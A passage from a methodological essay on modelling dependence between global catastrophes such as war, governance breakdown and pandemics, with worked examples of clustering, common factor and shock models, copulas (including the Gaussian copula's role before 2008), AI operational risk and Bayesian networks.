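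The events are linked only because it is uncertain whether the stressed period will come. If the period were certain to come, war would have a probability of 0.50 and a pandemic 0.25, but news of a war would no longer be evidence of stress, so the lift would be 1. A steady and predictable pressure should therefore be included in the marginal probabilities. It creates dependence only to the extent that its severity or effects are uncertain.

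For any two of these events, A and B, with s as the probability of the stressed period,

lift = 1 + s × (1 − s) × (gap for A) × (gap for B) / (P(A) × P(B))

where an event's gap is its probability with stress minus its probability without it. War has a gap of 0.4 and the pandemic 0.2, which gives a lift of 1.75. War and the technology shock have a lift of 1.5. If an event has no gap, its lift with every other event is 1, and it doesn't belong in this cluster however closely its subject resembles theirs.

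A modeller who is unsure about an event can take it out of the cluster, keep its marginal probability the same, and recalculate:

| Arrangement | All four | At least one |
|---|---|---|
| All four in the cluster | 0.00945 | 0.520 |
| Technology shock outside | 0.0048 | 0.563 |
| Pandemic outside | 0.0039 | 0.540 |
| War outside | 0.0039 | 0.560 |
| All four independent | 0.0012 | 0.597 |

Removing any one event from the cluster cuts the probability of all four occurring by about half or more, but changes the probability of at least one occurring by less than a tenth. Whether an event's membership is worth debating therefore depends on which probability the modeller needs. Removing the technology shock has the smallest effect on the probability of all four but the largest effect on the probability of at least one.

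The effect of rivalry on technology is the hardest case to decide. Rivalry could set off a race to deploy dangerous technology before anyone understands it, as the example assumes, or it could delay the technology by cutting off trade and scientific exchange. If the technology shock had a probability of 0.15 with stress and 0.35 without, its marginal probability would still be 0.30, but the probability of all four events would fall to 0.0025. An analyst who considered only whether stress affects technology, and not in which direction, could get that probability wrong by a factor of nearly four.

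### From a list of causes to a diagram

The modeller can begin by listing, for each event, the factors that would make it more or less likely within the chosen window. For war, the list might include rivalry, disputed territory and the failure of deterrence. For the pandemic, it might include secret weapons programmes, laboratory accidents and weak inspection. Any factor that appears on the lists for two events may link them.

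Very broad entries need care because one like "globalisation" could go under all four events and put them all in one cluster. A useful entry is something that might or might not be present, so that a modeller could give it a probability and say how each event's probability would change if it were present.

It also helps to start from a cause and ask what it affects. The Cascade Institute (2025), a Canadian research centre, does this in its list of global stresses. Under "demographic divergence", for example, it describes ageing populations in rich countries and poor job prospects for the young in poorer ones, and it lists health, the economy, and social order and governance as the systems affected. A modeller who only listed the causes of each catastrophe might miss such an indirect pressure.

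The next step is to draw an arrow from each cause to whatever it affects. Two events are candidates for the same cluster if a path of arrows leads from one to the other, or if paths from a common cause lead to both. The diagram shows which safeguards appear on several paths. It also helps with combinations of three events. If war affects the pandemic only through governance breakdown, anyone who already knows whether governance has broken down learns nothing more about the pandemic from news of a war.

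A shared consequence is easy to mistake for a shared cause. A war and a pandemic could each cause an economic depression, but that is no reason to expect them to occur together. Among futures with a depression, they can even look like substitutes, because a war already explains the depression and so makes a pandemic less likely to have been the cause.

Feedbacks complicate a causal diagram because the arrows form a loop. The usual solution is to draw a separate box for each factor in each period. The diagram can then show war in one decade weakening governance in the next, which raises the chance of war in the decade after that.

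### Asking people what triggers what

A few experts can discuss all twelve possible arrows from one event to another when there are only four events, but 33 risks have 1,056 possible arrows. The World Economic Forum divides the work among the respondents to its annual survey, who come from business, academia, government, international organisations and civil society.

The survey for the 2026 edition ran in August and September 2025. Each respondent saw ten risks drawn at random from the 33 and, for each one, chose up to five risks from the full list that it was likely to trigger. 934 people paired at least one risk with a consequence, so at most about 283 of them saw each risk. On the published map, the size of a risk's node reflects how many times respondents named a link into or out of it. The lines reflect how often respondents chose a risk as a consequence, and the map leaves out links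 that fewer than 25% of respondents identified. Inequality was the most connected risk for the second year in a row, closely followed by economic downturn.

The 25% presumably refers to the people who saw the risk in question, since a quarter of all 934 would be 234 people, more than four-fifths of those who could have named a given link. The limit of five answers also restricts how many links the map can show. If everyone who saw a risk used all five choices, at most twenty of its 32 possible consequences could reach 25%, however many of them are real.

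A line on the map shows that many respondents believe two risks are linked, but not how strong they think the link is. Everyone might agree that one risk raises the chance of another only slightly. Respondents also couldn't record that one risk makes another less likely, as a war might reduce the chance of a technology shock. If two risks share a cause that isn't on the list, they may have no line between them.

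Asking what is "likely" to follow an event can also favor outcomes that are common anyway over those whose probability the event raises by a larger factor. In the worked example, war raises the probability of a technology shock by a factor of 1.5, to 0.45, and that of a pandemic by a factor of 1.75, to 0.175. Someone choosing likely consequences of war would therefore pick the technology shock first, because its probability is higher. The word "triggered" should discourage such answers, since it refers to causes. But economic downturns are common, and their prominence on the map may partly reflect how often people expect one anyway.

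The survey is still a reasonable way to decide which links to study more closely, and a later section describes an attempt to fit the Forum's 2013 data to a record of events. However, the map's colours represent the five subject headings, not clusters, so anyone who wants groups based on the links has to choose a rule for forming them.

### Turning pairs into groups

Suppose twenty experts consider the six pairs in the example. Fourteen link war with governance breakdown, nine link governance breakdown with the pandemic, and eight link the pandemic with the technology shock. Five link war with the technology shock, four link war with the pandemic, and three link governance breakdown with the technology shock.

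The simplest rule is to link every pair of events that enough experts named, then group all events connected by a chain of links. With a threshold of eight votes, all four events form one cluster, although half the pairs are not directly linked. A threshold of nine excludes the technology shock, and a threshold of ten leaves only war and governance breakdown together. One expert's change of mind could therefore halve the estimated probability that all four events occur together.

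A stricter rule puts events in the same cluster only if every pair is linked. With a threshold of eight votes, and starting from the strongest link, this rule puts war with governance breakdown in one cluster and the pandemic with the technology shock in another. If each pair keeps its joint probability from the stressed-period model and the two clusters are independent, the probability that all four events occur is 0.07 × 0.045, or about 0.0032. With the same votes, the chain rule gave one cluster and a probability of 0.00945.

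For larger networks, researchers often use methods that compare the number of links inside a group with the number expected if the same nodes were connected at random. This comparison reduces the influence of a risk like inequality, which has so many links that a rule that follows chains of links could pull nearly everything into its group. These methods usually have their own settings, and a modeller should report how changing them affects the clusters.

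### What clustering from data would need

Where good records exist, a statistical method can find the groups without expert votes. In *Clustering of multivariate tail dependence using conditional methods*, O'Toole, Rohrbeck and Richards (2025) grouped 59 sites in the Republic of Ireland by how extreme wind and extreme rain occur together, using weekly data for the winters from 1990 to 2020.

They first converted wind and rain at each site to a common scale, so that differences in typical rainfall wouldn't affect the result. They then took the weeks when one variable was in roughly its top 15% and modelled the other one. If the extreme variable has the value y, the other is

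α × y + y^β × Z

where α measures how closely the second variable follows the first, β how much its spread changes as the first becomes more extreme, and Z is the remaining random variation. This approach, known as conditional extremes, works whether or not the two variables still go together at the most extreme levels.

After fitting the model in both directions at every site, O'Toole and colleagues calculated how much the fitted models differed between each pair of sites. An algorithm then picked a few representative sites, assigned every other site to the representative with the most similar model, chose a new representative for each group, and repeated the last two steps until the groups stopped changing. This produced three groups, roughly covering the east, centre and west of the country. The geographical pattern is fairly convincing because the algorithm didn't use the sites' locations.

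But these groups contain sites where wind and rain are related in a similar way, whether or not the sites have storms in the same week. At Derryhillagh in the west, when one of the two variables was in its top 5%, the other was too about 41% of the time, eight times the rate under independence. At Malahide, near Dublin, the two were almost never in their top 5% together. Applied to catastrophes, the method might group countries where war and governance breakdown are related in similar ways, but it would not show whether those two events belong in the same cluster.

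A study of tanks for liquefied natural gas addresses that question more directly. On a ship, the liquid can slosh against the tank walls hard enough to damage them, especially if the impact covers a large area. Dematteo, Clémençon and colleagues (2018), in *Sloshing in the LNG shipping industry*, used 36 pressure sensors in a small replica tank and looked for groups of sensors that record extreme pressures together, with the extremes in each group independent of those in the others. Without such groups, there are 2³⁶ − 1, or about 69 billion, possible combinations of sensors. Clustering leaves far fewer combinations to consider, which is also why it helps with catastrophes.

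The sloshing study had 145,326 observations from each sensor. The Irish winter data contain at most about 800 weeks per site, of which about 120 pass the threshold. Global catastrophes have no comparable record, and there is no agreed scale for comparing the severity of a governance breakdown with that of a war. Expert nominations therefore have to replace the measured distances between events, and an expert's picture of a stressed world the extreme weeks.

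Even with data, some of these decisions require judgement. Kilcar, in the north-west of Ireland, moved from the eastern group to the central one and back as O'Toole and colleagues raised the threshold for an extreme week. When they used four groups instead of three, Malahide formed a group by itself. They also acknowledge that the final groups don't reflect the uncertainty in the fitted models. With membership this unsettled for rainfall, experts can't be expected to draw firm boundaries between groups of catastrophes.

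### Overlaps, outsiders and definitions

Some events could reasonably belong to two clusters. For example, international stress may make both war and an engineered pandemic more likely, and lax laboratory inspection may do the same for an engineered pandemic and certain technology shocks. Putting the pandemic in only one cluster would omit one of these links. Models with more than one common factor, including some copula models, can represent both.

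The modeller may count the second link twice by adding it to probabilities that already include it. Suppose lax inspection has a 0.5 chance of occurring, independent of international stress, and doubles the risk of a pandemic. If the modeller keeps 0.25 and 0.05 as the probabilities under good inspection and doubles them under lax inspection, the overall probability of a pandemic rises from 0.10 to 0.15. To keep it at 0.10, the modeller must lower the probabilities under good inspection to about 0.167 and 0.033.

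An event that shares no cause with the others can still be dependent on them if it could cause one of them, so the lack of a common cause isn't enough reason to leave it outside every cluster. For example, a very large volcanic eruption could cause a famine that breaks down governance, even though international rivalry can't cause an eruption. The modeller may still leave the eruption out, because the joint probability can't exceed the small probability of the eruption itself. A technology shock that becomes less likely under stress would also fall outside the cluster, but it needs a link with a lift below 1 because it isn't independent.

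The choice of clusters also depends on how the modeller defines the events. Suppose we merge war and governance breakdown into a single event, "collapse of the international order", which occurs if either does. Its probability in the stressed-period model is 0.33. Merging them raises the probability that every event on the list occurs from 0.00945 to about 0.030, although the underlying risks are the same. The probability that at least one event occurs is still 0.520. A statement such as "three of the four events occur" therefore means little without the definitions of the events.

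Splitting events can create dependence without a causal mechanism. Every "nuclear war between great powers" is also a "great-power war", so if a list contains both, the lift reaches its limit of 5. Experts would rightly report a very strong link, but a model that treated it as causal would count the same war twice.

The World Economic Forum has to make such choices for all 33 of its risks. "State-based armed conflict" covers civil wars, terrorism and assassinations as well as wars between states, so a line to it on the map could refer to any of these. A separate survey of business executives lists cyber warfare as its own risk, alongside cyber insecurity. Artificial intelligence ranks only 30th in the two-year outlook, and the report suggests this may be partly because respondents treat it as part of other risks, such as armed conflict or misinformation.

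Some of the definitions include causes. The definition of disruptions to critical infrastructure mentions cyberattacks and extreme weather, so a respondent who links extreme weather to infrastructure failure may be repeating the definition. Modellers can avoid much of this problem by settling the definitions before anyone nominates a link. For each pair of events, they can check that either could happen without the other and that neither definition mentions the other.

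## Models in which events share a cause

To model a cluster, modellers need a formula that gives every combination of its events a probability. The formula in the stressed-period example used a cause that was either present or absent. Other standard formulas cover conditions that vary in degree, such as international rivalry, and causes that strike several systems on the same day, such as a severe solar storm. Modellers also use copulas to describe the dependence between events without specifying its cause.

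### A common factor

In the standard common factor model, each event has a score, and the event occurs if its score falls below a threshold:

score of event i = √r × Z + √(1 − r) × eᵢ

event i occurs if its score is below Φ⁻¹(pᵢ)

Z is the common factor, a random number from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). Every event uses the same Z, so a very low value lowers all the scores. Each event also has its own random number, eᵢ, which comes from the same distribution and is independent of Z and of the other events' numbers.

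The coupling strength r, between 0 and 1, is the share of the variation in each score that comes from the common factor. It is also the correlation between any two scores. The square roots keep the standard deviation of every score at 1 for any r. Event i has marginal probability pᵢ, and a standard normal variable falls below the threshold Φ⁻¹(pᵢ) with that probability. In the four-event example, the thresholds are −0.84 for war and for governance breakdown, −1.28 for the pandemic and −0.52 for the technology shock.

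A modeller can get the joint probabilities by simulation:

1. Draw one value of Z.
2. Draw a separate eᵢ for each event.
3. Calculate the scores and record which events fall below their thresholds.
4. Repeat many times and count how often each combination occurs.

If r is 0, the events are independent. If r is 1, every score equals Z, so every future with a pandemic also has a war, as in the fully nested arrangement. Setting r to 0.34 gives war and governance breakdown a joint probability of 0.07, the same as in the stressed-period model, and gives all four events a joint probability of 0.014. With this r, the probability of war is 0.15 and that of a pandemic is 0.06 when Z is average. These probabilities rise to 0.66 and 0.44 when Z is −2.

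In 10,000 runs, that combination would occur about 141 times, give or take 12. A combination with probability 0.0003 would occur about three times, so estimating very rare combinations requires millions of runs.

The 0.34 describes the scores, which nobody observes. The ordinary correlation between the two events is only 0.19.

Events need not all respond equally to the factor. Peters, Shevchenko and Wüthrich (2009), in *Dynamic operational risk*, model banks' losses from causes such as fraud and failed systems, and show how to give each risk its own sensitivity to the factor. The correlation between two scores is then the product of the two sensitivities. For the World Economic Forum's 33 risks, a modeller would need 33 sensitivities instead of 528 correlations. A sensitivity can also be negative, which would suit a technology shock that rivalry delays. However, the model cannot represent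 a link that only two events share. If war has a sensitivity of 0.8 and the pandemic 0.5, their correlation has to be 0.4.

Z is also hard to identify. Peters and colleagues note that common factors are often unobservable and that practitioners fall back on generic descriptions, such as changes in politics, regulation or technology. Werner and colleagues describe an alternative in which the modeller picks explanatory variables that are easier to judge and derives the dependence from them. The stressed period is a simple example of such a variable, because an expert can at least imagine one.

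Peters and colleagues model dependence between the yearly rates at which losses occur, and treat the losses as independent once the rates are known. Even if the rates of two rare events are perfectly correlated, the lift is only about 1 + c², where c is the standard deviation of each rate divided by its mean. In their illustrative simulation c² is 0.2, and the same relative spread would give two rare events a lift of just 1.2. For a lift of 10, the standard deviation would have to be three times the mean. A shared condition that variable would have almost no effect most of the time and a very large effect occasionally, so it would be hard to distinguish from a shock.

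### Common shocks

Reliability engineers deal with shocks whenever a plant has backup equipment. Two pumps may each fail for reasons of their own, but one flood can disable both. The beta-factor model needs only the probability p that each pump fails and the share β of those failures that come from the shared cause:

P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term is the probability of the shared shock, and the second is the probability that both pumps fail separately. Suppose two events each have probability 0.01 over fifty years, and a tenth of that probability comes from a shared shock. The shock then has probability 0.001 and each event's separate causes have probability 0.009, so both events occur with probability 0.001 + 0.009², or about 0.00108. This is almost eleven times the probability of 0.0001 they would have if they were independent.

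More than nine-tenths of the joint probability comes from the shock. Halving the chance of a flood would therefore nearly halve the risk of losing both pumps, while making each pump more reliable in ordinary use would reduce it only slightly.

The model is crude because the shock triggers everything or nothing. It also assumes that the shared cause accounts for the same share of every event, which can't hold when one shock links events with different marginals. A shock with probability 0.05 would account for half the probability of the pandemic in the four-event example but only a quarter of the probability of war. The modeller can instead fix the probability of the shock, call it c, and set each event's separate causes to (p − c) / (1 − c), which preserves the marginals. A value of 0.045 for c again gives war and governance breakdown a joint probability of 0.07:

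| Model | War and governance | War and pandemic | All four | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.040 | 0.020 | 0.0012 | 0.597 |
| Stressed period | 0.070 | 0.035 | 0.0095 | 0.520 |
| Common factor, r = 0.34 | 0.070 | 0.040 | 0.014 | 0.504 |
| One shock to all four | 0.070 | 0.054 | 0.045 | 0.537 |

The three models with dependence give the same probability that war and governance breakdown both occur, but their probabilities for all four events occurring together differ by a factor of nearly five. Part of this gap arises because the models imply different probabilities for the other pairs of events. The rest comes from how each model links the events. If a shared shock always triggers all four events, most of the probability of events occurring together falls in futures where all four occur.

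The Marshall-Olkin model, named after the statisticians Albert Marshall and Ingram Olkin, allows a separate shock for every possible group of events. With two events, A and B, there are three kinds of shock: one that triggers only A, one that triggers only B, and one that triggers both. Each kind arrives at its own constant rate, λ, and an event occurs when the first shock that can trigger it arrives. The probability that A has not occurred by time s and B has not occurred by time t is

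exp(−λ_A × s − λ_B × t − λ_AB × max(s, t))

Event A occurs after time s and event B after time t only if no A-only shock arrives before s, no B-only shock arrives before t, and no shared shock arrives before the later of the two times.

Unlike the common factor model, this model gives the dates of events as well as their probabilities. In the example with two events of probability 0.01, a shared shock starts both at the same moment. If the modeller counts only pairs that start within a year of each other, the 0.001 from shared shocks stays the same, while the 0.000081 from separate causes falls to about 0.000003. The joint probability hardly changes, whereas it would fall by 96% if the events were independent.

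The full model needs a rate for every group, so four events require fifteen rates, as many numbers as the complete joint distribution. It saves work only if the modeller can set most of the rates to zero. The rates can't be negative, so no pair can have a lift below 1. Because the rates are constant, a war in year 3 does not change the chance of a pandemic in year 10 unless the same shock triggered both.

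### Pairs do not settle triples

The joint probabilities of pairs of events do not determine the probability that three events all occur, as the earlier example of war, governance breakdown and a pandemic showed. Suppose experts agree that each of three events has probability 0.01 and that each pair has a joint probability of 0.00108. The probability that all three occur could then be anywhere from 0 to 0.00108.

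Each of the models picks a different point in this range:

| Model | Each pair | All three |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| A separate shock for each pair | 0.00108 | 0.000027 |
| Common factor, r = 0.454 | 0.00108 | 0.00026 |
| One shock to all three | 0.00108 | 0.0010 |

The two shock models differ by a factor of about 36 on the probability that all three pumps fail. A panel could therefore estimate the pair probabilities carefully and still leave the triple probability very uncertain. It would help more to ask the experts what kind of cause they have in mind. A flood that reaches every pump corresponds to the last row, while faults that each affect a different pair of pumps correspond to the second. If the experts can't say, the modeller should report the results from several rows.

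### Copulas

When nobody has a convincing account of the cause, or when the modelled quantities are sizes, such as deaths or financial losses, instead of yes-or-no events, the modeller can use a copula. A copula is the joint distribution of the quantities' ranks, where a loss at its 90th percentile has rank 0.9 whether it is measured in lives or dollars. This lets the modeller choose the dependence separately from the marginals, which are the distributions of each quantity on its own.

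Sklar's theorem, from 1959, guarantees that this separation is always possible. If F₁ to Fₙ are the marginal distributions, any joint distribution F has a copula C for which

F(x₁, ..., xₙ) = C(F₁(x₁), ..., Fₙ(xₙ))

The theorem also works in the other direction. Any copula combined with any set of marginals gives a valid joint distribution.

For two yes-or-no events with probabilities p and q, the formula reduces to a single number, their joint probability C(p, q). Any copula with C(0.2, 0.2) = 0.07 fits war and governance breakdown equally well. Peters and colleagues therefore warn that the copula may not be unique for discrete quantities and that using one for counts of events needs care. The choice of copula still matters because it determines the probabilities of combinations of more than two events and how the joint probability changes as the events become rarer.

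The Gaussian copula takes its dependence from correlated normal variables. Its input is a table of correlations that real quantities could have all at once (a later section gives the test). *Quantitative Risk Management* (Embrechts, Frey and colleagues, 2020), a set of lecture slides for the textbook of that name, describes how to simulate the copula by drawing correlated normal numbers, converting each to its rank, and then converting each rank to a value of the modelled quantity. If every correlation equals r, the model is the same as the common factor model.

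The t copula adds one step. After drawing the correlated normal numbers, the modeller multiplies them all by the same random amount, then converts them to ranks using Student's t distribution. The degrees of freedom, ν, control how much that amount varies. With a small ν, the amount is occasionally very large, which makes all the numbers extreme at once. With a very large ν, the amount hardly varies and the result is close to the Gaussian copula.

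### Why the Gaussian copula has no tail dependence

Tail dependence is the probability that one quantity is extreme given that another is, in the limit of ever more extreme values. The Gaussian copula has zero tail dependence for any correlation below 1.

Suppose two scores have correlation ρ and one of them has come out at −h, far into the bad tail. The other then has a mean of −ρh and a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²). To reach −h as well, it has to fall a further (1 − ρ)h below its mean. In standard deviations, that distance is

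h × √((1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ))

If ρ is 0.5, this distance is about 0.58h. For an event with probability 0.01, h is 2.33, and the second score has to fall 1.3 standard deviations below its mean. For an event with probability 0.0001, it has to fall 2.1 standard deviations below. The distance is zero only if ρ is 1. Otherwise, it grows without limit as the events become rarer, so the probability that the second score falls that far approaches zero.

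In the t copula, an extreme value of one score is often a sign that the shared random amount is large. In that case the other score is likely to be extreme too, however rare the event. The difference is easiest to see in the probability of a second event given the first, when both have the same marginal probability and the correlation is 0.5:

| Marginal probability of each event | Gaussian | t with ν = 4 |
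|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| 0.001 | 0.054 | 0.26 |
| 0.0001 | 0.023 | 0.26 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.25 |

The two copulas differ by a factor of almost five for one-in-a-thousand events, but for one-in-ten events they would be hard to tell apart without a great deal of data. This is a serious problem for anyone who estimates a correlation from minor wars and small outbreaks and then applies it to catastrophes, because the common events provide little evidence about which copula to use.

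Tail dependence matters less when a modeller directly sets the strength of dependence between a single pair of events. At a marginal probability of 0.01, a Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.72 gives the same joint probability as the t copula with a correlation of 0.5, so nobody could distinguish the two copulas from that pair alone.

Setting a correlation to zero in the t copula doesn't make two events independent, because the shared random amount still affects both. With ν = 4 and zero correlation, two events of probability 0.01 occur together with probability 0.00095, more than nine times the value under independence.

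### Clusters within clusters

Using one copula for all the events often forces very different pairs into the same pattern. In a t copula, a single ν applies to every pair. The Clayton and Gumbel copulas, from the Archimedean family, usually have one dependence parameter. They treat all groups of the same size alike, as Embrechts and colleagues point out. They do offer a choice of tails, since the Clayton copula has tail dependence at the low end and the Gumbel copula at the high end, according to Peters and colleagues.

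Nesting makes these copulas more flexible. The modeller joins the events in each cluster with one copula, and then joins the clusters with another. With the Clayton copula, the joint probability of two events is

C(p, q) = (p^(−θ) + q^(−θ) − 1)^(−1/θ)

where a larger θ means stronger dependence. Suppose war and governance breakdown form one cluster with θ = 0.33, and the pandemic and the technology shock another with θ = 0.20. The formula gives joint probabilities of 0.070 and 0.045, as in the earlier two-cluster example, where independence between the clusters gave all four events a probability of 0.0032. To link the clusters, the modeller puts 0.070 and 0.045 back into the same formula. A weak outer link of θ = 0.1 raises the probability of all four to 0.0060.

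This outer link can't be stronger than the link inside either cluster, or the result may not be a valid distribution. Here its largest permitted value is 0.20, which gives about 0.009. The restriction suits most clusters, since a cluster is meant to group the most closely linked events. But it rules out a model in which war has a stronger link to the pandemic than to its own cluster.

Insurers use a looser version that works on sums of losses. *Copula-based hierarchical risk aggregation* (Derendinger, 2015) gives the example of a company that insures cars and earthquake damage in both Switzerland and Italy. The company joins the two car portfolios with one copula and the two earthquake portfolios with another, adds up the losses in each pair, and joins the two sums with a third copula. Each step needs a copula for only two quantities, which is much easier to justify than one for all four.

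But the tree doesn't determine the full joint distribution. The company in the example could calculate its total losses but not its losses in Switzerland, because no step joins Swiss cars to Swiss earthquakes. The full distribution is determined under the extra assumption that, once the total for a branch is known, the losses within it are independent of all losses outside it. Derendinger doubts that this is reasonable in practice. Without it, a tree for catastrophes could give the total damage from all four events but not the probability of a war and a pandemic together.

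### Mortgage securities before 2008

The Gaussian copula had its largest practical test in finance. A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) is a security that pools many loans or bonds and divides the income into slices. Defaults reduce the income of the riskiest slice first. The safest slice loses money only if a large part of the pool defaults, so its value depends on how closely the defaults are linked. *The Formula That Killed Wall Street* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014) explains that banks used Gaussian copula models to estimate the distribution of losses on such pools.

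Modeling CDOs built on mortgages required a default probability for the underlying assets and a correlation between them. The available evidence came largely from years of rising American house prices, when few borrowers defaulted and trouble in one region rarely spread to others. Then prices fell across the country, and borrowers in many places defaulted together. The crisis began in summer 2007 and had brought the global banking system close to collapse by autumn 2008.

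Salmon (2009) blamed the formula and its best-known author, David X. Li, in the *Wired* article *Recipe for Disaster*. Salmon wrote that the formula made people so much money that they largely ignored warnings about its limits.

A simple pool shows how hard it is to separate the formula from its inputs. Suppose a pool contains a very large number of equal loans and the safest slice loses money if more than 20% of them default. The figures are illustrative:

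| Copula | Default probability of each loan | Correlation | Chance that the safest slice loses money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 5% | 0.05 | 0.01% |
| Gaussian | 10% | 0.05 | 2.0% |
| Gaussian | 5% | 0.20 | 2.3% |
| Gaussian | 10% | 0.20 | 12% |
| t with ν = 4 | 5% | 0.05 | 4.7% |

With the Gaussian copula, doubling the default probability and raising the correlation from 0.05 to 0.20 makes a loss about a thousand times as likely. Bad inputs alone were therefore enough to produce a disaster. But keeping the first row's inputs and switching to a t copula also raises the risk by a factor of more than 400, so a bank that did this would have seen that the slice was far from safe.

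The people who ran the models knew about this weakness. In *A device for being able to book P&L*, MacKenzie and Spears (2014) report that five "quants", the mathematical modellers at banks and funds, gave them an opinion of the Gaussian copula in interviews before the crisis. Four were critical, including three who had helped develop it. The fifth came closest to defending it, but he also said it lacked "fat tails", meaning that it made extreme events too rare. Another criticism was that the model joined the marginal distributions without describing how defaults develop over time.

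Market prices also contradicted the model. If it were right, one correlation would have explained the prices of every slice of a pool, but traders always needed a higher correlation for the safest slice than for the middle ones. Investors may have thought a general collapse was more likely than the model implied. The effort of buying a slice may also explain the difference. One interviewee said that investors wouldn't do the legal and administrative work for the tiny return that was fair according to the model, so they demanded more.

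MacKenzie and Spears attribute the model's survival to its use by banks' accountants and risk controllers as well as their traders. A trader whose model differed too much from the accountants' could lose the right to count a deal's expected future profit immediately, which affected bonuses. If the risk controllers' model showed the position as badly hedged, the trade might not happen. Better alternatives appeared later in the decade, but MacKenzie and Spears found only one bank that adopted one, a model by the quant Martin Baxter, and that bank was a fairly small participant in the market.

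The copula was partly to blame because it understated the probability of joint extremes and reduced a difficult judgement to one convenient number. The inputs were probably at least as much to blame, and the users had reasons to keep the model regardless of its faults. A better copula might not have changed much, since data from the calm years couldn't have shown which value of ν to use.

The case also gives a reason to be wary of consensus. Two of the quants told MacKenzie and Spears that the model fitted prices because everyone used it with similar inputs. Catastrophe modellers who all adopt the same copula will also agree with each other, and no market in catastrophes exists that could later prove them wrong.

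Bank regulators had taken a stricter approach to operational risk. Under the Basel II rules, as Peters and colleagues describe them, a bank had to add together the risk measures for its separate operational risks, which amounts to assuming perfect dependence. It could use lower correlations only if it convinced its national supervisor that they were sound, including in periods of stress. For catastrophes, assuming perfect dependence would give the upper limit on joint probability, which is useful to report but too pessimistic for a best estimate.

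### Borrowed distributions for AI risk

*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) proposes using these methods where companies put AI systems into existing processes. The main obstacle is that there is little data on how such systems fail, so Perrier uses a "lookalike distribution", which takes its shape from a comparable process with a longer record. For a warehouse robot with AI, the modeller might use the picking times of older automated equipment. The modeller can add a small probability, ε, of a much worse failure from a heavy-tailed distribution, or start with the old distribution unchanged and refit it as data on the new system arrive.

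Perrier illustrates this with an invented business that forecasts demand, picks goods in a warehouse and delivers them. A Gaussian copula links the three stages. Using AI at every stage reduces the chance that the total cost or delay exceeds 30 units from 17% to 5%, but raises the average of the worst 5% of outcomes from 50 to 63. A second version of the simulation moves the business between working and failed states instead of using a copula. In that version, using AI at every stage raises even the average cost or delay, although Perrier concludes that AI typically lowers it.

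Perrier's numbers are hypothetical. They give the AI forecaster a 2% chance of drawing its error from a distribution meant to represent rare, large mistakes. That distribution has a mean of about 3.7, while the forecaster's ordinary errors have an average size of about 8, so the mistakes meant to be large are usually smaller than the ordinary ones. A borrowed tail distribution can easily be wrong in this way.

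The proposal leaves the hardest choices to judgement: which older process is similar enough, how likely extreme failures are, and how heavy their tail is. Perrier suggests that experts choose the last two until data arrive. The older processes supply only the marginal distributions, so the modeller has to assume the correlations between stages and adjust them if AI seems likely to change them. Because the copula is Gaussian, failures at different stages have no tail dependence, however heavy their separate tails are. To represent a fault that disables all three stages at once, the model would need a common shock or a different copula, and the modeller couldn't estimate the strength of either from an older warehouse robot's record.

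## Models in which one event changes the probability of another

Many accounts of catastrophe describe one event causing another. A war, for example, can wreck institutions and leave laboratories uninspected. The models in this section quantify such accounts, usually by specifying how likely each event would be if another had happened. Common factors, shared shocks and copulas, by contrast, link events without making any of them a cause of another.

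### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network adds probabilities to a causal diagram of the kind described earlier. No path of arrows may lead from an event back to itself, and each event has a table with its probability for every combination of its direct causes.

Suppose war can break down governance, either of these can lead to an engineered pandemic, and the technology shock has no arrows at all:

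| Event | Direct causes | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| War | None | 0.20 |
| Governance breakdown | War | 0.35 with a war, 0.1625 without |
| Pandemic | War, governance breakdown | 0.05 with neither, 0.164 with war only, 0.193 with breakdown only, 0.289 with both |
| Technology shock | None | 0.30 |

These tables keep the marginal probabilities from the earlier sections, and the joint probability of war and governance breakdown is again 0.07. To find the probability of any combination, the modeller multiplies one entry from each table. The probability of all four events is 0.20 × 0.35 × 0.289 × 0.30, or about 0.0061, five times the value under independence.

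The network can also be used to infer probabilities against the direction of its arrows. If a pandemic has happened, the probability of a war rises from 0.20 to about 0.42, although no arrow leads from the pandemic to the war.

This network needs eight numbers, while the full joint distribution needs fifteen. The network needs fewer because some pairs of events have no arrow between them, and the difference grows quickly with the number of events. If twenty events have at most three direct causes each, the network needs no more than 160 numbers, while the full joint distribution needs over a million. But every extra cause doubles the size of an event's table. A pandemic with ten possible causes would need 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination of causes, and few experts could estimate them all.

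### The noisy-OR

The noisy-OR formula fills in a large table from a few numbers. It assumes that each cause, if present, has its own independent chance of triggering the event. The event fails to happen only if every cause that is present fails to trigger it, so

P(event) = 1 − (1 − b) × (1 − w₁) × (1 − w₂) × ...

where each w is the chance that one of the causes present would trigger the event by itself. The background term b is the probability that something outside the diagram triggers it.

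This formula gives the pandemic's table above when b is 0.05 and the values for war and governance breakdown are 0.12 and 0.15. With a war and no breakdown, the probability of a pandemic is 1 − 0.95 × 0.88 = 0.164. With both, it is 1 − 0.95 × 0.88 × 0.85 = 0.289. For ten causes, the formula would need eleven numbers, while a full table would need 1,024.

The background term covers terrorism, laboratory accidents and every other cause missing from the diagram. Without it, a pandemic could occur in the model only if a war or a governance breakdown also occurred, and the marginal probability of a pandemic would fall from 0.10 to 0.053.

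Experts can easily misread the question. The 0.12 is the chance that the war itself sets off a pandemic, while 0.164 is the probability of a pandemic in a future with a war and no breakdown. If an expert gives the second number, the modeller has to convert it to the first: 1 − (1 − 0.164) / (1 − 0.05) = 0.12.

The formula's main weakness is that it can't represent synergy between causes. Suppose either a peaceful world or working institutions is enough to control pathogens, but losing both raises the probability of a pandemic to 0.60. The noisy-OR gives 0.289 for that case, and using 0.60 instead would double the probability of all four events to about 0.0126. The standard formula also can't represent a cause that makes an event less likely, so a war that delays a technology shock needs an ordinary table. A sensible compromise is to fill in the table with the formula and then ask experts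 about the few rows where several causes are present.

### Cross-impact analysis

In cross-impact analysis, experts estimate how each event would change the probability of every other event. The method began as *Future*, a game that Gordon and Olaf Helmer designed in the mid-1960s for the Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical Company (Gordon, 1994, *Cross-Impact Method*). Each card showed a possible event and its probability, and players rolled a twenty-sided die to find out whether the event happened. If it did, they turned the card over and read how the probabilities of other events changed.

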